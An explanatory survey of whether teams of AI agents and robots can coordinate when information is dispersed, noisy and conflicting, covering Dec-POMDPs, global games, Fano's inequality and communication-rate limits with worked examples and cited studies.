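# Whether teams of AI agents coordinate when their information is dispersed, noisy and conflicting

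## Dispersed, noisy and conflicting information: the basic setting

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, called agents, that share an environment. Each agent observes, may exchange messages, and chooses its own actions. In current research, an agent is usually either a large language model (a program that learned from text to read and write prose and code) or a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that a program learned by trial and reward. Some teams have a controller that assigns the work, but many do not. In *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) define autonomy as having no such controller, so that each agent decides independently, based on its own payoff and the information it has.

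Agents in a team coordinate when they choose actions that fit together, for whatever reason. They cooperate when they act for a shared goal, which includes giving each other the help or information they need. Agents that share a goal can still fail to coordinate because they know different things.

Fault diagnosis is an example. Large online shops run on microservices, small programs that call one another to answer a single customer request. Engineers can diagnose a failed request from traces (which follow the request from service to service), metrics (running measurements of each component) and logs (the text messages that each program writes). *Agentic Memory Enhanced Recursive Reasoning for Root Cause Localization in Microservices* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a real failure in which a request timed out at the front end of a shop. The trace narrowed the possible sources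 to five: two running instances, two services and one machine. Only the metrics for the recommendation service and one of its instances fluctuated. Logs from two instances showed trouble in the recommendation service as a whole, which made a defect in a single instance unlikely. The cause was corrupted network packets in that service, which engineers could not have identified from the trace, the metrics or the logs alone.

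Zhang and colleagues assign each kind of record to its own language-model agent and set a coordinating agent above them. Without the coordinator, could the trace, metric and log agents still agree on one repair? If they did, would it be because of their information, or would they have agreed anyway?

### Dispersion, noise and conflict

Information is dispersed when each agent sees only part of it. *Silo-Bench* (2026), a test environment for teams of language models, calls this an information silo. Each agent holds only local data, and the team has to communicate to compute a globally correct answer. The part that matters can be tiny. In one database timeout that *TrioXpert* (2025) describes, only 12 of more than 8,000 trace spans (each the record of one operation) were abnormal, so an agent holding almost any other slice of that trace would have seen a healthy system.

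Noise means that what an agent sees may be wrong. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, distinguish limited sensors, which cannot tell some states of the world apart, from noisy ones, which give a faulty reading with some probability. Sharing can fill in what one agent could not see, but it does not correct a faulty reading, which only further readings with separate errors can expose. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, met this problem with driverless mining trucks at Volvo. Staff often write the fault ticket in the field after the truck has stopped, so its timestamp can be several minutes late, but automated log analysis requires a fault window accurate to within a few seconds.

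Information conflicts when observations or reports point to different actions, which can happen without noise. In another case from Zhang and colleagues, several traces led to an e-mail service while other alerts in the same period showed errors in a currency service, and all of those alerts may have been accurate. Noise can also occur without conflict, as when three agents misread the situation in the same way and their agreement hides the error.

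Volvo tickets are another source of conflict because they sometimes include the reporter's own theory of the fault. Seegers and colleagues give that theory to only one analyst agent, give the others a neutral description of the symptoms, and rank a hypothesis higher when several analysts reach it independently. The team's top three hypotheses included the faulty file in 10 of 12 past incidents, compared with 8 for a single agent with the same model and tools, at about nine times the cost. That difference is too small to be reliable evidence that the team does better. The individual incidents are more informative. In one, the single agent followed a misleading theory, and in another, only the analyst that had received the theory produced a fully correct explanation. Because the reporter's theory can either mislead or help, a team cannot simply discard a conflicting report.

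Agents can settle a conflict by voting, but voting has its own weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues compared their system with mABC, in which several agents analyse each alert separately and then vote. On data from a working shop, mABC ranked the true cause first in 52% of cases, compared with 69% for their system. They attribute the gap partly to inconsistent votes when local analyses disagree, but they did not isolate this effect, and the two systems differ in many other ways. The tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, by default.

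### A running example

A much smaller problem has all three difficulties. The world is in one of two equally likely states, A or B. Each of three agents receives a private signal, which only that agent sees and which is right with probability 0.8. Each agent must then name the state.

The information is dispersed because each agent holds one of the three signals. It is noisy because each signal is wrong one time in five, and conflicting because the three signals do not all match in 48% of rounds (1 − 0.8³ − 0.2³).

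An important assumption is that the signals are independent given the state. Once the state is fixed, one agent's error carries no information about whether another agent errs too. Real teams easily violate this assumption. The Volvo analysts all start from the same condensed evidence files, so a mistake in those files could mislead all of them, and their agreement would then look like stronger evidence than it is.

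### The Dec-POMDP

The standard model for a team with one shared reward and separate observations is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amato (2024) lists its nine parts, which are shown below for the running example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| N | the agents | 1, 2, 3 |
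| S | the possible states, with starting probabilities | A and B, ½ each |
| Aᵢ | the actions open to agent i | name A, name B |
| P(s′ \| s, a) | the probability that joint action a leads from state s to s′ | the state never changes |
| R(s, a) | one reward for the whole team | for instance, the number of correct answers |
| Ωᵢ | the observations that agent i can receive | signal "A", signal "B" |
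| O(o \| a, s′) | the probability of the joint observation o | each signal right with probability 0.8, independently given the state |
| T | the horizon, or number of steps | one decision, after the signal |
| γ | the discount on later rewards | 1 (no discount) |

A joint action lists what each agent does, and a joint observation lists what each agent sees. The reward must depend on more than agreement, because otherwise the team could maximize it by always naming A and ignoring every signal.

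A local policy πᵢ maps agent i's own history hᵢ of past observations and actions to its next action aᵢ, written πᵢ(hᵢ) = aᵢ. A joint policy is a set of local policies, one per agent, and the optimal joint policy has the highest expected total reward. This framework also covers language models. Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, treat the prompt as the observation and the generated text, including any message to a teammate, as the action. The language model's context window limits how much history the agent can use.

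An agent working alone under uncertainty can compress its whole history into a belief state, which assigns a probability to each state of the world, and update it by Bayes' rule. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014) explain in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that a team generally cannot do this, because each agent is also uncertain about what the others have observed and now believe. The agents' separate observations may therefore give the team no common estimate of the state to act on.

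Dispersed information makes optimal coordination hard to compute. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013; journal version 2002) proved that solving a Dec-POMDP optimally is NEXP-complete for two or more agents when the horizon is finite and shorter than the number of states. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and a complete problem is among the hardest in its class. No algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP of this kind optimally in polynomial time, and Bernstein and colleagues expect any exact method to need doubly exponential time in the worst case. With a single agent, the problem is PSPACE-complete if the agent sees the state imperfectly, and P-complete, hence solvable in polynomial time, if it sees the state in full.

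Amato illustrates the growth by counting policies. Over T steps, an agent with |A| actions and |Ω| observations has |A| raised to the power (|Ω|ᵀ − 1)/(|Ω| − 1) deterministic policies, and the number of joint policies is the product of the agents' individual counts. Three agents with two actions and two observations each have about 2 million joint policies over three steps and about 35 trillion over four.

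The proof translates a known NEXP-complete puzzle into a problem for two agents. The puzzle asks whether tiles of given types can fill a square grid so that all neighbours are compatible, and a short description can specify an enormous grid. In the two-agent version, each agent sees one randomly chosen grid position, but not the other agent's, and names a tile. The team avoids a penalty only if the two tiles could belong to one legal tiling. To avoid the penalty in every case, both agents' policies must therefore encode the same legal tiling of the entire grid. The difficulty lies in finding that tiling, because afterwards each agent only has to look up its square.

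The theorem is about planning. Oliehoek and colleagues assume that a planner with the full model computes the joint policy in advance, and the agents then carry it out using local information. Language-model agents facing a new fault usually have no such plan. The theorem is also about the worst case, so it does not predict whether a particular team will fail on a particular fault. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identified easier classes of problems, some of them solvable in polynomial time. The easier classes include some problems where the agents' actions and observations have little effect on one another. They also found that adding communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any class they studied.

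If every agent received every observation immediately, without error and with no penalty for communicating, the team could act as one decision maker. The full-information benchmark is the value that decision maker would achieve. Oliehoek and colleagues prove the ordering Q\* ≤ Q_POMDP ≤ Q_MDP, where Q\* is the best value that the separate agents can reach, Q_POMDP the value with pooled observations, and Q_MDP the value if the true state were visible. Q_POMDP is the benchmark, and it is the fair standard for a team because the gap between it and the team's value reflects only what the agents failed to pool. In the running example, the benchmark is the result of seeing all three signals and going with the majority. That choice can still be wrong. In about one round in 125, all three signals are false, and exchanging messages cannot correct the error.

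### Measuring information in bits

The entropy of a quantity X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures uncertainty about X in bits. If a fault is equally likely to lie in any of four services, the entropy of its location is 2 bits, and finding it takes two yes-or-no questions.

Conditional entropy, H(X | Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average after observing Y. If a trace always rules out two of the four services, 1 bit remains.

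Mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), is the number of bits of information one quantity gives about another. The trace gives 1 bit about the fault. In the running example, the state starts with 1 bit of entropy, and a private signal that is right four times in five leaves about 0.72 bits. The mutual information is about 0.28 bits, so the signal removes little more than a quarter of the uncertainty.

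Mutual information between two quantities is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, use conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), which measures how much X reveals about Y once Z is known. For example, a log entry that only repeats the trace gives no information about the fault once the trace is known. They use this measure to test how much one agent's history reveals about another agent's action beyond what the second agent's own history reveals.

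### Five ways for actions to fit

When the actions of several agents fit together, at least five things can lie behind it.

1. Luck. Three agents that flip coins in the running example all name the same state one time in four.
2. A shared habit. The agents all name A whatever they see, perhaps because they are copies of one model with one bias.
3. A cue that all can see. A public display shows a letter, and every agent names it.
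4. Exchanged information. The agents tell one another their signals and go with the majority.
5. A model of the partner. One agent predicts what another will do, from what it knows of that agent's situation, and chooses an action to match.

Luck is chance coordination, in which the agents' choices would fit together just as often if they were unconnected. Genuine coordination depends on what the agents observe, tell or infer about one another, and would change if that changed. The clearest cases are those in which agents exchange information or model their partners. Chen and colleagues' agents send messages, and during training a component of each agent learns to predict the hidden facts of the task and the partner's action. Oliehoek and colleagues point out a difficulty with partner models, which is that the partner may be modelling the first agent in turn, leading to an endless series of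 beliefs about beliefs.

It is disputed whether shared habit counts as genuine coordination. Tessera and colleagues note, as a reason against counting it, that agents trained together tend to develop arbitrary conventions that work well but break down with an unfamiliar partner. Yet some problems seem to need a convention. Amato describes two agents that score well only if they pick matching actions, but both options look equally good to each agent separately, so individual value estimates cannot break the tie. The tiling proof is a clearer case, since its two agents succeed entirely through a plan they share in advance and no joint policy does better. A definition of coordination that excluded all habit would therefore exclude an optimal policy. It may be more useful to distinguish habits that take account of observations from habits that ignore them, though even the first kind need not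 involve any attention to the partner.

Public cues raise a similar doubt. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues give their agents a correlation device, a common source of randomness that lets them match their actions without communicating or sharing observations. The actions change with the cue, so the match between them does depend on something the agents observe, but no agent learns anything about another from the cue.

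One common case is hard to place among the five. Suppose each agent in the running example names the state its own signal shows. The agents exchange no messages and none models another, yet all three answers agree in 52% of rounds, against 25% for coin flips, because all three signals depend on the same state. Someone who compared the team only with coin flips could easily conclude, wrongly, that its agents share information. To tell whether they do, an experimenter has to intervene, for instance by changing what one agent sees and checking whether the other agents' choices change too.

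## How well agents can act together on noisy signals without talking

In the running example, the right answer for each agent is the true state, whatever the others answer. In many tasks, the right choice also depends on how many others make it. For example, a robot's attempt to lift a heavy beam succeeds only if enough other robots lift too. If the robots cannot talk, each has to use its own reading of the weight to judge both how hard the job is and whether the others will join in.

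### Global games

Economists study this problem with global games, in which an action is worth taking only if enough other players take it, and each player gets a noisy private signal of a common state. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) starts with an example from Carlsson and van Damme, who introduced these games in 1993. Two players decide separately whether to invest. Staying out pays 0. Investing pays θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not, where θ is the state of the economy.

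If both players know θ, each should invest when it is above 1 and stay out when it is below 0, whatever the other does. Between 0 and 1, each player should do what the other does. "Both invest" and "both stay out" are then equilibria, meaning neither player gains by switching alone, and the theory does not predict which will occur.

Private noise removes this ambiguity. Suppose each player's only information about θ is a signal x, equal to θ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The player's expected value of θ is then x. If the other player invests only above a cutoff k, the probability that the other stays out is Φ((k − x)/(√2 σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the expected payoff from investing is x minus that probability. For a player whose signal is at the cutoff, the probability is ½, however small the noise, so the expected payoff is k − ½.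 That player must be indifferent between investing and staying out, so ½ is the only cutoff both players can share.

Every other strategy can also be ruled out. A player with a signal below 0 stays out even if the other is sure to invest. A player with a signal just above 0 knows this and thinks there is a nearly even chance that the other's signal is below 0, so they stay out too. Repeating this argument raises the signal below which players always stay out from 0 towards ½. The same argument in reverse lowers the signal above which they always invest from 1 towards ½.

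The players now agree reliably when the noise is small, but sometimes on the worse outcome. If θ is 0.4, both almost certainly stay out and earn nothing, although each would have earned 0.4 if both had invested.

Some evidence suggests that language models also coordinate better on private signals. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had language-model agents act as investors deciding whether to withdraw early from a mutual fund. Withdrawing becomes more attractive as more investors withdraw. When all the agents knew the true state of the fund's investments, and that state could support either everyone withdrawing or everyone staying, agents with identical prompts formed different beliefs about one another and only some withdrew. When each agent received a slightly different private signal, they coordinated near the cutoff between withdrawing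 and staying that theory predicts.

Agents trained by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from repeated trial and reward, did the opposite. They settled on a sharp cutoff when they knew the state, but under noisy signals they withdrew too often and stayed divided. Anand and colleagues inferred the language models' beliefs from the models' written reasoning, so their explanation is less certain than the choices they observed.

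### Threshold policies and coordination efficiency

Vasconcelos and Touri (2023), in *On the coordination efficiency of strategic multi-agent robotic teams*, ask how far noise degrades coordination in a global game with N robots. A remote server knows the difficulty X of a task and broadcasts it over a separate noisy channel to each robot, so that robot i receives

Yᵢ = X + Zᵢ.

X and the noise Zᵢ are normally distributed with mean zero and variances σ_X² and σ_Z², and the noise is independent across robots. A robot that stays out earns 0. A robot that joins earns a benefit minus X, and the benefit grows with the number of other robots that join.

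The robot's best estimate of the difficulty, given a signal y, is αy, where α = σ_X²/(σ_X² + σ_Z²). If the two variances are equal, the robot halves its reading, because an extreme reading is probably partly due to noise.

Under a threshold policy, a robot joins whenever its signal is at or below some value τ. Vasconcelos and Touri prove that if all the other robots use the same threshold, the best reply is also a threshold policy. A higher signal suggests that the task is harder and that the other robots have also received higher signals, so fewer of them will join. The expected cost of joining therefore rises with the signal while the expected benefit falls, and the two cross exactly once. In equilibrium, each robot's best reply to the shared threshold is to use that same threshold. However, *Global Games with Noisy Information Sharing* (Mahdavifar, Beirami and colleagues, 2015) shows that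 when agents exchange noisy reports before acting, a threshold that depends only on an agent's belief about the state no longer works.

In the numerical example, the benefit equals the share of robots that join, and the team is infinitely large. As the noise vanishes, the equilibrium threshold approaches ½, the same cutoff as in the investment game. Vasconcelos and Touri take this as the standard. The fully informed action, A\*, is to join if X ≤ ½ and to stay out otherwise. Coordination efficiency is the average probability that a robot takes that action:

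efficiency = (1/N) Σᵢ P(aᵢ = A\*).

### The limit from Fano's inequality

Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, gives a minimum error rate for any policy, based on the uncertainty about A\* that remains after an agent sees its signal. Let p be the probability that an agent's action aᵢ differs from A\*, and let h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) be the binary entropy, the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p.

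1. The agent computes aᵢ from Yᵢ, so aᵢ cannot reveal more about A\* than Yᵢ does. Hence H(A\* | Yᵢ) ≤ H(A\* | aᵢ).
2. With only two actions, anyone who knows aᵢ and whether it is a mistake also knows A\*. The uncertainty about A\* given aᵢ is therefore the uncertainty about whether the agent erred, which is at most h(p).
3. Together these give h(p) ≥ H(A\* | Yᵢ). Since h rises steadily from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = ½, the error probability p is at least h⁻¹(H(A\* | Yᵢ)), where h⁻¹ is the inverse of h on that range.

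The result is

efficiency ≤ 1 − h⁻¹(H(A\* | Yᵢ)).

An agent that errs more than half the time satisfies the bound anyway. Vasconcelos and Touri state the bound for robots that all use the same policy, but it applies to each agent separately, so it also holds for the average of a team whose agents use different policies but have equally noisy signals.

In the running example, A\* is to name the true state. A signal that is right with probability 0.8 leaves h(0.2) = 0.722 bits of uncertainty, so efficiency is at most 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. An agent reaches this limit by naming the state its signal shows.

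### Agreement and correctness

Efficiency averages over the agents separately, so it does not measure whether their errors coincide. Several simple policies for the running example show how much information this omits.

| What the three agents do | Efficiency | Unanimous | All three right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own signal | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.512 | 0.896 |
| All follow one public signal that is right with probability 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
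| All name A whatever they see | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each flips a coin | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

When each agent follows its own signal, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right with probability 0.896. Someone has to count the three answers to use that majority. An agent acting alone is right with probability 0.8, so hearing the others' signals could raise its probability of being right by 0.096.

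Private signals and a single public signal are equally efficient but suit different tasks. If the team succeeds only when all three agents are right, the public signal is much better, because the agents are then wrong on the same occasions instead of different ones. If the agents' answers are counted as votes, private signals are better because their errors are independent.

Agreement and correctness need separate measures. If only agreement were measured, agents that always name A would rank above agents that follow their own signals. Correcting for the agreement expected by chance would still not measure how often the team is right.

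A team can be right without using its information. Suppose each agent's private signal is independently correct with probability 0.8, and the team earns a reward only when every agent is right. Three agents that follow their signals succeed with probability 0.512, hardly more than the 0.5 they would get by always naming A. Four agents that follow their signals succeed with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and their best joint policy without messages is to ignore the signals and always name the same state.

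### Why equilibrium play coordinates less efficiently

Vasconcelos and Touri compare the equilibrium policy with a certainty-equivalent policy, under which a robot treats its best estimate as the true difficulty and joins when αYᵢ ≤ ½. They set σ_X² to 1 and vary the noise variance from 0 to 20. Robots using the equilibrium policy earn substantially more expected utility, but those using the certainty-equivalent policy coordinate more efficiently.

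The efficiency half of this result follows from the definitions, although Vasconcelos and Touri call the result counter-intuitive. After a robot sees its signal, its belief about X is a normal distribution centred on its best estimate. If the estimate is below ½, X is more likely than not to be below ½, so joining is more likely than not to match A\*. The certainty-equivalent policy therefore chooses the action more likely to match A\* at every signal. No policy can have higher efficiency, and the equilibrium policy must be less efficient wherever it differs.

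The equilibrium policy differs because each robot also considers what the others have seen. The average difficulty is 0, so a robot with an unusually high signal can infer that most others probably have lower ones and will join. This makes joining attractive even when its best estimate of the difficulty is somewhat above ½, and with a noise variance of 1 it joins up to an estimate of about 0.72. The equilibrium policy earns more because each robot that joins also raises the benefit for all the others that do.

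With a noise variance of 20, the equilibrium threshold is about 21, more than four standard deviations above the average signal, so the robots join almost regardless of the signals they receive.

The robot example also shows that the Fano bound is not always attainable. In the running example, either signal leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty. But for the robots, a signal far from the threshold leaves almost no uncertainty about A\*, while one close to it leaves almost a full bit. When both variances are 1, the average uncertainty is about 0.64 bits and the bound is 0.84, but the best possible policy reaches only 0.79. The bound therefore rules out efficiency targets above it, but some targets below it may also be unattainable.

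### Efficiency depends on a convention

Efficiency also assumes that a fully informed agent has only one right action, but for some values of X there are two. When the difficulty X is between 0 and 1 in the robot example, a fully informed robot should join if all the others join and stay out if all the others stay out. Vasconcelos and Touri acknowledge in a proof that both actions are possible in this range, and they use the cutoff at ½ to choose between them. When σ_X² is 1, X falls in this range 34% of the time. If X is 0.3 and every robot stays out, they agree perfectly and none could gain by joining alone, but their efficiency is zero because X is below the cutoff.

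In a later paper, *Multi-Agent Coordination under Poisson Observations*, the same researchers, Vasconcelos and Touri (2025), model agents that count discrete signals, as bacteria do when they sense molecules. They prove that with full information, only "all join" or "none join" can be an equilibrium. If only some agents joined and at least broke even, an agent that had stayed out could earn more by joining, because its own arrival would raise the benefit. Unlike in their earlier work, they assume that when both outcomes are equilibria, fully informed agents choose the one with the higher payoff, so the agents join whenever full participation covers the cost. For the robots in the earlier example, this moves the cutoff from ½ to 1.

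The 2025 paper leaves efficiency to future work, but its convention can be applied to the earlier example with a noise variance of 1. The table also includes robots that always join.

| Policy | Expected utility per robot | Efficiency, cutoff ½ | Efficiency, cutoff 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the best estimate | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Equilibrium | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Always join | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

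Under the new cutoff, the equilibrium policy coordinates more efficiently than acting on the best estimate. This reversal holds at every noise level, because the equilibrium robot's cutoff for its estimate always lies between ½ and 1. The trade-off between utility and efficiency in the 2023 paper therefore results partly from the chosen standard.

Robots that always join earn the most, even though they use no information. Always joining is still not an equilibrium, because a robot with a very high signal would do better to stay out. Reports of coordination efficiency should state which equilibrium counts as correct and include the payoff. The running example avoids this problem because the true state is the right answer whatever the other agents name.

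### States that look alike to the whole team

Fano's inequality limits how well an agent can do with only its own signal. A team that pools its signals can do better, but only if the combined signals distinguish between states that need different actions. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) proves a limit for teams whose combined signals do not distinguish between such states.

Suppose that s states produce exactly the same joint observation. Let C(xᵢ) be the set of actions that are right in state xᵢ, and suppose that no action is right in two of the states. The team has nothing by which to tell the states apart, so it must choose its action from the same probability distribution P in all of them. Its probability of success in state xᵢ is P(C(xᵢ)). Because the sets do not overlap, these probabilities sum to at most 1:

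P(C(x₁)) + … + P(C(x_s)) ≤ 1.

Dividing by s shows that average success is at most 1/s when the states are equally likely. Otherwise, the same argument limits success to the probability of the most likely state.

Randomising cannot raise a team's average success rate across states. A team that always takes the same action may succeed every time in one state, but then it fails in all the others. A team that randomises evenly between one right action for each of the s states succeeds with probability 1/s in every state. This raises the worst case from zero to 1/s and leaves the average unchanged.

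Discussion cannot raise average success either. Each message can depend only on what its sender has seen, any random numbers the sender draws, and earlier messages. By induction, the whole conversation depends only on the joint observation and the random numbers, so it has the same distribution in all s states. Talking lets agents share information, which helps when they have seen different things, but it gives the team as a whole no new information about the world. Only a new observation, such as a query result or an outside hint, can provide that. A hint of b bits can raise average success to at most 2ᵇ/s.

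The condition that no action is right in two states is essential. For example, if restarting an entire service fixes any of three faults, a team can repair the service without knowing which fault occurred. Heng also gives an intermediate case with three states, in which the right actions are {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. Any fixed choice fails in one state, but choosing a, b or c with equal probability succeeds two-thirds of the time in every state.

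Heng tested how language models behave under the limit by giving gpt-6-sol records of three teams that commit, revert and re-apply changes to a shared setting. Each record had 60 events, and the model had to name the version currently in force. The last event was visible in one form of the task and hidden in the other, with 40 tasks in each form. Hiding it left three possible histories with three different answers, so the chance level was one third.

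The model solved every task when the event was visible, but when it was hidden, the model solved 12, 17 and 14 of 40 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. A planner working with a verifier solved 13 of 40, and a majority vote over five samples solved 13 of 39. None of these five scores was significantly above chance. Adding either a sentence that named the current version or a tool that could read the hidden event brought the score back to 40 of 40.

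These scores could not have refuted the theorem, because Heng built the tasks to satisfy its assumptions. They suggest that the prompts did not accidentally hint at the answers, and they show how a model responds when it lacks the information it needs. In a follow-up with 80 new tasks, where chance would give about 27 correct answers, Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 13 and 21 and Claude Haiku 5.5 between 0 and 6, depending on the set-up. In 76 of the 80 tasks, Haiku named the version that had been in force before the hidden event, which was wrong because the event always changed the version. Several copies of Haiku would therefore have agreed almost every time on a wrong answer.

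## What limited messages can add, and what they cannot

In discussion, an agent can pass its observation to another that needs it, but the team as a whole gains no new information about the world. Information theory sets a minimum number of bits for passing on the observation.

### Coordination capacity

*Coordination Capacity* (Cuff, Permuter and Cover, 2009) examines which joint patterns of action a network can produce when each link carries a limited number of bits per action. A joint pattern is a probability distribution over combinations of actions, such as one in which agents X and Y choose the same option 90% of the time.

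If the agents are free to choose all their actions and share a source of randomness, they can produce any pattern without exchanging messages. For example, three agents could feed the current time into the same random number generator and use the result to look up their parts in a plan they made beforehand.

Shared random numbers are not enough when one agent's action depends on something only it can see. Suppose agent X has to work on whichever service it finds broken, and agent Y sees nothing itself. The random numbers do not reveal which service is broken, so Y can adjust to X only if X sends a message.

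In the two-agent version, agent X's actions X₁, …, Xₙ are drawn independently from a known distribution p(x). X sees the whole sequence and sends agent Y a message of nR bits, where R is the rate in bits per action. Y then chooses its own actions Y₁, …, Yₙ. Cuff and colleagues define two standards for success.

- Empirical coordination requires the long-run frequencies to match the target. If Pₙ(x, y) is the share of the n rounds in which the pair (x, y) occurs, then the total variation ½ Σ |Pₙ(x, y) − p(x, y)| must tend to zero in probability as n grows.
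- Strong coordination requires the probability distribution of the whole sequence to approach that of n independent draws from the target, again in total variation. A statistician with the complete record could then not reliably tell the two apart.

Two agents that strictly alternate between "both left" and "both right" meet an empirical target of playing each half the time. They fail the strong standard, and an opponent who noticed the alternation could predict every move.

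### The minimum rate

Two agents can achieve empirical coordination only if their communication rate R satisfies R ≥ I(X; Y), the mutual information between their actions in the target pattern.

1. Agent Y's actions depend on X's only through the message, so nR ≥ I(X₁…Xₙ; Y₁…Yₙ).
2. Since X's actions are independent across rounds, that quantity is at least the sum of the single-round terms I(Xₜ; Yₜ).
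3. With p(x) fixed, mutual information is a convex function of the way Y responds to X. The average of the single-round terms is therefore at least the mutual information of the average pattern, which approaches I(X; Y).

To show that any rate R above I = I(X; Y) is enough, suppose the agents prepare a list of 2ⁿᴿ action sequences for Y, each drawn at random from p(y). Each sequence has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿᴵ of having the right joint frequencies with X's actions. When n is large, the list almost certainly contains a sequence that fits, and X sends that sequence's position in the list.

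Suppose X's action is a fair bit and Y should match it 90% of the time. Seeing Y's action leaves h(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits of uncertainty about X's, so the agents must communicate 1 − 0.47 ≈ 0.53 bits per action. Matching 50% of the time takes no communication, 75% takes 0.19 bits, and 99% takes 0.92. A perfect match takes 1 bit, and nearly half of that is needed to go from 90% to 100%.

If the rate is zero and Y has no observation of its own, Y's actions must be independent of X's. The agents in the running example do have their own observations.

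### Dividing tasks

Fitting together does not always mean matching. In Cuff and colleagues' task-assignment example, the world gives X one of k tasks at random, and Y has to choose one of the others, each equally often. Naming X's task would take log₂ k bits. The minimum is only

I(X; Y) = log₂ k − log₂(k − 1) = log₂(k/(k − 1)).

This is 1 bit for two tasks, 0.58 for three and 0.15 for ten. Agent Y needs only enough information to avoid X's task, not to identify it, and with many tasks even a random choice rarely matches X's.

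With three agents and three tasks, the number of bits needed depends on who can talk to whom. If X writes to Y and Y writes to a third agent, Z, the first link needs log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, because Y's and Z's tasks together determine X's. The second link needs only 0.58 bits, because Z just has to avoid X's task and Y can take whichever task is left.

If X instead writes to Y and Z separately, a straightforward method takes 0.58 bits on one link and 1.58 on the other, 2.17 in total. Giving Y and Z default tasks reduces the total to 1.84. Y does task 1 and Z does task 2, but if X has one of those tasks, it tells the agent with that default to switch to task 0. This takes 0.92 bits on each link. Cuff and colleagues reduce the total to 1.78 by first sending both agents a very rough hint about X's task and choosing the defaults to suit. The exact minimum is unknown, but it is at least 1.58.

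The defaults are a shared habit, and the agents need messages only for the exceptions. Y's choice depends on X's task as well as on habit, but an observer who noticed that Y does task 1 two-thirds of the time could easily attribute this to habit alone.

An agent's own observation can also replace part of a message. Suppose X and Y are assigned different tasks from a set of three, and Y must tell Z which task remains. Y knows its own task, so it knows X has one of the other two, and X needs to send Y only 1 bit instead of 1.58.

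### What shared randomness adds

Shared randomness never lowers the communication rate needed for empirical coordination. If a random plan works well on average, at least one fixed version of it works as well, and the agents can agree on that version in advance.

Strong coordination is different because Y's choices must also look random. Without shared randomness, the message has to supply part of that randomness. The minimum rate is then Wyner's common information,

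C(X; Y) = min I(X, Y; U),

where the minimum is over all variables U that make X and Y independent once U is known. With enough shared randomness, the rate drops back to I(X; Y).

In the two-agent task example, U can be a random split of the tasks into two equal halves, one for each agent, so that each can pick independently within its half without risk of a clash. For an even number of tasks k, X then has to send 2 − log₂(k/(k − 1)) bits per action without shared randomness. With ten tasks, this is 1.85 bits, compared with 0.15 with shared randomness. For the lower rate, the agents need log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 shared random bits per action, which they can obtain without learning anything about X's task.

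*Strong Coordination over a Line Network* (Bloch and Kliewer, 2013) extends this to three agents patrolling a border. Agent 1 can write only to agent 2, and agent 2 only to agent 3. A simple approach, describing every earlier action in full, takes H(X₁) bits on the first link and H(X₁, X₂) on the second. With unlimited shared randomness, the minimum rates are I(X₁; X₂, X₃) and I(X₁; X₃).

For example, if agent 1's move is a fair bit and each later agent copies its predecessor 90% of the time, full descriptions take 1 bit on the first link and 1.47 on the second, while the minimum rates are 0.53 and 0.32. If agents 2 and 3 swap places in the network but keep the same pattern of behaviour, both links need 0.53 bits, because the message for agent 2 now has to pass through agent 3, which needs less of it. Bloch and Kliewer conclude that the network should have the same shape as the dependence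 between the actions.

### Noisy and interfering channels

The links discussed so far deliver every bit correctly. In *Coordination in State-Dependent Distributed Networks* (2015), Larrousse, Lasaulce and Wigger study two agents with no separate message link. Only agent 1 knows the changing state X₀. After each round, agent 2 receives a noisy signal Y that depends on the state and on both agents' actions, X₁ and X₂. Agent 1's actions must therefore both earn a payoff and carry information, and agent 2's actions can interfere with the signal it receives.

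If agent 1 knows the entire sequence of states in advance, the agents can produce a pattern in the long run exactly when some auxiliary variable V satisfies

I(X₀; X₂) ≤ I(V; Y | X₂) − I(V; X₀ | X₂).

The left side is the amount of information that agent 2's actions carry about the state. On the right, V is the code that agent 1 embeds in its actions. The first term is how much agent 2 can learn about V from the signal, given its own action. The second is the information lost by fitting the code to the state. More noise lowers the first term and so limits how closely agent 2 can follow the state.

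In this model, communication does not help if agent 1 knows only past and present states. Agent 2 can act only on earlier signals, which carry no information about the current state because states are independent from round to round. Agent 2 might as well repeat one fixed action while agent 1 adapts to the state and to that action. Communication would help with a persistent fault, because a message about yesterday's state would still be useful today.

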